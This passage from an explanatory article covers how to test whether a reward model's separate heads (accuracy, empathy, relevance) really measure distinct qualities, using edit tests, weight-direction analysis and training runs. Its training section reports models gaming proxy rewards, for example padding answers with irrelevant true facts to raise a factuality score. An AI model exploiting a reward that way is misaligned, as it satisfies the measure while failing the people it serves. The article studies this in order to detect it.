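The study of five surface features described earlier used edited pairs in a similar way, but its reward models gave only one score. Shi and colleagues come closer to testing a named score. They had GPT-4o write empathetic and unempathetic answers with similar factual content, had the smaller GPT-4o-mini write short neutral ones, and asked people to rate the empathy of each. The best automatic scorer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people about which answer in a pair was more empathetic 79.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% for an older measure of warmth. The test shows whether a scorer responds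 to empathy, but it can't show whether the scorer ignores everything else, because no pairs differ only in a fact.

### Scores must move, and must also stay still

Chen, Chen and colleagues define these two requirements exactly. *Invariance* is the probability that a judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the quality being judged unchanged. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes that quality.

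A judge can have any combination of invariance and sensitivity, so neither score implies the other. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Averaging the two scores gives 0.5 for both judges, so the average can't distinguish them.

When a reward model has several heads, each edit can test both sensitivity and invariance. Inserting an error, for example, tests whether the accuracy head's score changes (sensitivity) and whether the empathy head's score stays the same (invariance). Because the scores are continuous, the auditor has to decide how large a difference counts as a change. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers invariance, so a fair comparison holds one of them fixed.

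Chen, Chen and colleagues did this with seven AI judges, who graded whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits. The judges' average sensitivity was then the 0.319 mentioned earlier, ranging from 0.09 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.56 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, the judges changed their verdict after 38% of edits that made a claim cover more cases and 26% of those that made it more definite. They detected the removal of a hedge only 21% of the time. In the patient's case, removing the hedge turns "this probably isn't cancer" into "this isn't cancer". These judges follow written instructions and are not reward model heads, but a head trained on their labels would be unlikely to learn the distinction.

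The study also shows that language models don't always make the edits they are asked for. Three people independently checked all 478 edits. Of the 288 meant to change a claim's meaning, the majority judged that 42 didn't do so in the way intended. The supposedly harmless edits were worse at first. The language model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim of their own, and a majority of the annotators saw a change of meaning in 67% of the first 46 padded or elaborated sentences. Rewording the instructions three times didn't stop this, but a program that rejected edits containing any of a fixed list of phrases cut the figure to 11%.

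### Inspect the directions that the heads use

Edits show how the scores change, and the model's weights may help explain why. A linear head's weights define a direction in representation space. The cosine between two heads' directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Two heads' scores can correlate even when their weights have a low cosine. Suppose the representation has two numbers, with a correlation of 0.8 across replies, and each head uses a different one. The cosine is 0, but the scores correlate at 0.8. Scores can also be uncorrelated when the cosine is high. Heads with weights (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9, but if the first number is the same for every reply and the other two are unrelated, the scores don't correlate.

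*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an open-source library for this kind of inspection and applies it to ArmoRM and to a single-score Skywork reward model. ArmoRM is awkward to analyse because it has 19 heads and a gate that changes their weights with each prompt. By default, the library averages the 19 directions, which ignores the gate, but it can also return them separately.

Nadaf measured the cosines between directions for four quality dimensions. They ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in the Skywork model. Since the Skywork model has only one head, these directions can't be the weights of separate heads. The library can compare ArmoRM's own heads, such as correctness and helpfulness, but Nadaf reports no such result.

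The library can also divide the reward among the model's 64 components, two in each layer. In ArmoRM, any two of the four groups of test pairs shared 6 to 8 of their ten largest contributors, compared with 9 or 10 in the Skywork model. ArmoRM may therefore handle different qualities more separately than the Skywork model does.

It is doubtful that the components contributing most to a score cause it, because a component can contribute without being necessary. Nadaf tested necessity by replacing a component's output with its output for the other response in the pair and measuring the change in the reward. The rank correlation between contribution and necessity averaged −0.03 in ArmoRM and −0.26 in the Skywork model, where the last layers contributed most to helpfulness but the first layers were most necessary. The test used only one pair for each of three dimensions, so the exact values are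 uncertain, but the results don't support treating large contributions as causes.

ArmoRM's averaged direction also had a cosine of at most 0.08 with directions for concepts such as verbosity and agreement, compared with up to 0.34 in the Skywork model. Averaging could explain part of this gap. If 19 heads had weight vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, and one matched a concept's direction perfectly, the average would have a cosine of only 1/√19 ≈ 0.23 with that direction. An auditor would have to examine each head separately to learn whether it responds to verbosity.

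### Train a model against one head

Training a language model against one head with reinforcement learning may reveal weaknesses that nobody suspected, because the training searches for any change that raises the score. An auditor can only make edits that someone has thought of.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, run at Meta with Llama 3.1 8B. The factuality reward came from an automatic checker that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence of each one. They trained the model on that reward alone and then with other rewards added. The results are averages over six benchmarks, and the win rates come from an AI judge.

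| Reward used in training | Claims supported by evidence | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Factuality | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Factuality and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Factuality and "relevance" | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Training on factuality alone raised the factuality score, but the answers got worse overall because some of the facts had little to do with the question. Also rewarding the number of facts made this problem worse. In an early run, the model answered a question about the lawyer Leon Wildes with one sentence on him and then a long list of true statements about immigration law.

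Two of these rewards don't quite measure what their names suggest. The factuality reward is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 gets 9/11 = 0.82, and one with 45 out of 50 gets 45/51 = 0.88, so the reward favours answers with more claims at the same level of accuracy. The "relevance" reward is an AI judge's verdict on whether the answer is better than the original model's, which is an overall preference. It restored the win rate, but a score for relevance alone might not have.

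The size of the factuality gain remains uncertain. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, repeated the method with a tenth of the training steps. The share of supported claims rose by only 1 to 3 points, and the number of supported claims fell, but such a short run is weak evidence about the full one. They also found irrelevant claims in 36% of the trained model's biographies, and the reward counted those claims as correct if evidence supported them.

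Lu and Jiang (2026) report even sharper side effects in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on mathematics problems. The trained model answered 53.5% correctly when they rewarded only correctness, 13.4% when they rewarded only clarity, and none when they rewarded only conciseness. When they weighted all three equally, it answered 35.9% correctly.

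Lu and Jiang also derive a formula that predicts the first movements before any training. A small training step multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(η × score) and rescales, where η is the size of the step. Any other quality then changes by approximately

change in quality = η × covariance of that quality with the score, among replies to the same prompt

Suppose the model is equally likely to give the patient three replies, with accuracy scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and empathy ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The covariance is −0.06, so a step of η = 0.5 to raise the accuracy head's score would lower average empathy by about 0.03. An auditor can calculate this for every dimension from a sample of replies, which takes far less compute than a training run. However, the formula covers only one small step. When Lu and Jiang trained on all three rewards, accuracy fell from a peak of 50%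 to 36%, a drop that was barely predictable from the covariances.

None of these experiments used one head of a multi-objective reward model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a claim checker, and most of Lu and Jiang's rewards are fixed rules. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used learned scores from separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and found that relevance and completeness competed during training. The nearest evidence for the patient's case is still the single run by Shi and colleagues in which training for empathy reduced factual recall and belief honesty.

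Accuracy can fall during empathy training even if the empathy head isn't faulty. Being both kind and accurate may be difficult for the model, and two perfectly separate heads would record that conflict correctly. But if training against the empathy head raises the accuracy score while doctors find no improvement in accuracy, the heads are mixed, and the accuracy head is responding to warmth. The auditor therefore needs to measure every dimension independently of the reward model.

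### What an auditor should ask to see

Before accepting that the dimensions are separate, an auditor should ask for the following, all on the kind of prompt that the model will meet in use:

1. A table of every head's response to every kind of edit, including control edits, in raw points and standard deviations. If responses to an edit vary by 0.2 from reply to reply, 100 independent replies give a standard error of 0.02, which is enough to tell a leak of 0.35 from one of 0.05.
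2. People's ratings of the same edited replies, from raters who don't know which version is the original. They should confirm that each edit changed only the intended quality.
3. The source of the labels for each head, and how well length and formatting alone predict them. If the same people rated all the dimensions in one sitting, the auditor also needs evidence that the ratings themselves were distinct.
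4. One training run against each head, with doctors or another independent source measuring all the dimensions before and after. A comparison run with the same prompts and number of steps but a different reward would help to show which changes come from the head.

When a head fails, probe results and cosines may show whether the information is missing from the representation or the head isn't using it, but they can't replace the edits. A developer who can run only one check should use the table of edits, since it needs no training run and directly shows whether an error in a kind reply lowers the right score.

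The auditor can reasonably accept some leakage, as long as an edit meant to change one quality moves the other heads' scores no more than it moves careful raters' scores for those qualities, allowing for sampling error. If accuracy and completeness fail this test but empathy passes, the developer can merge the first two scores and keep empathy separate.
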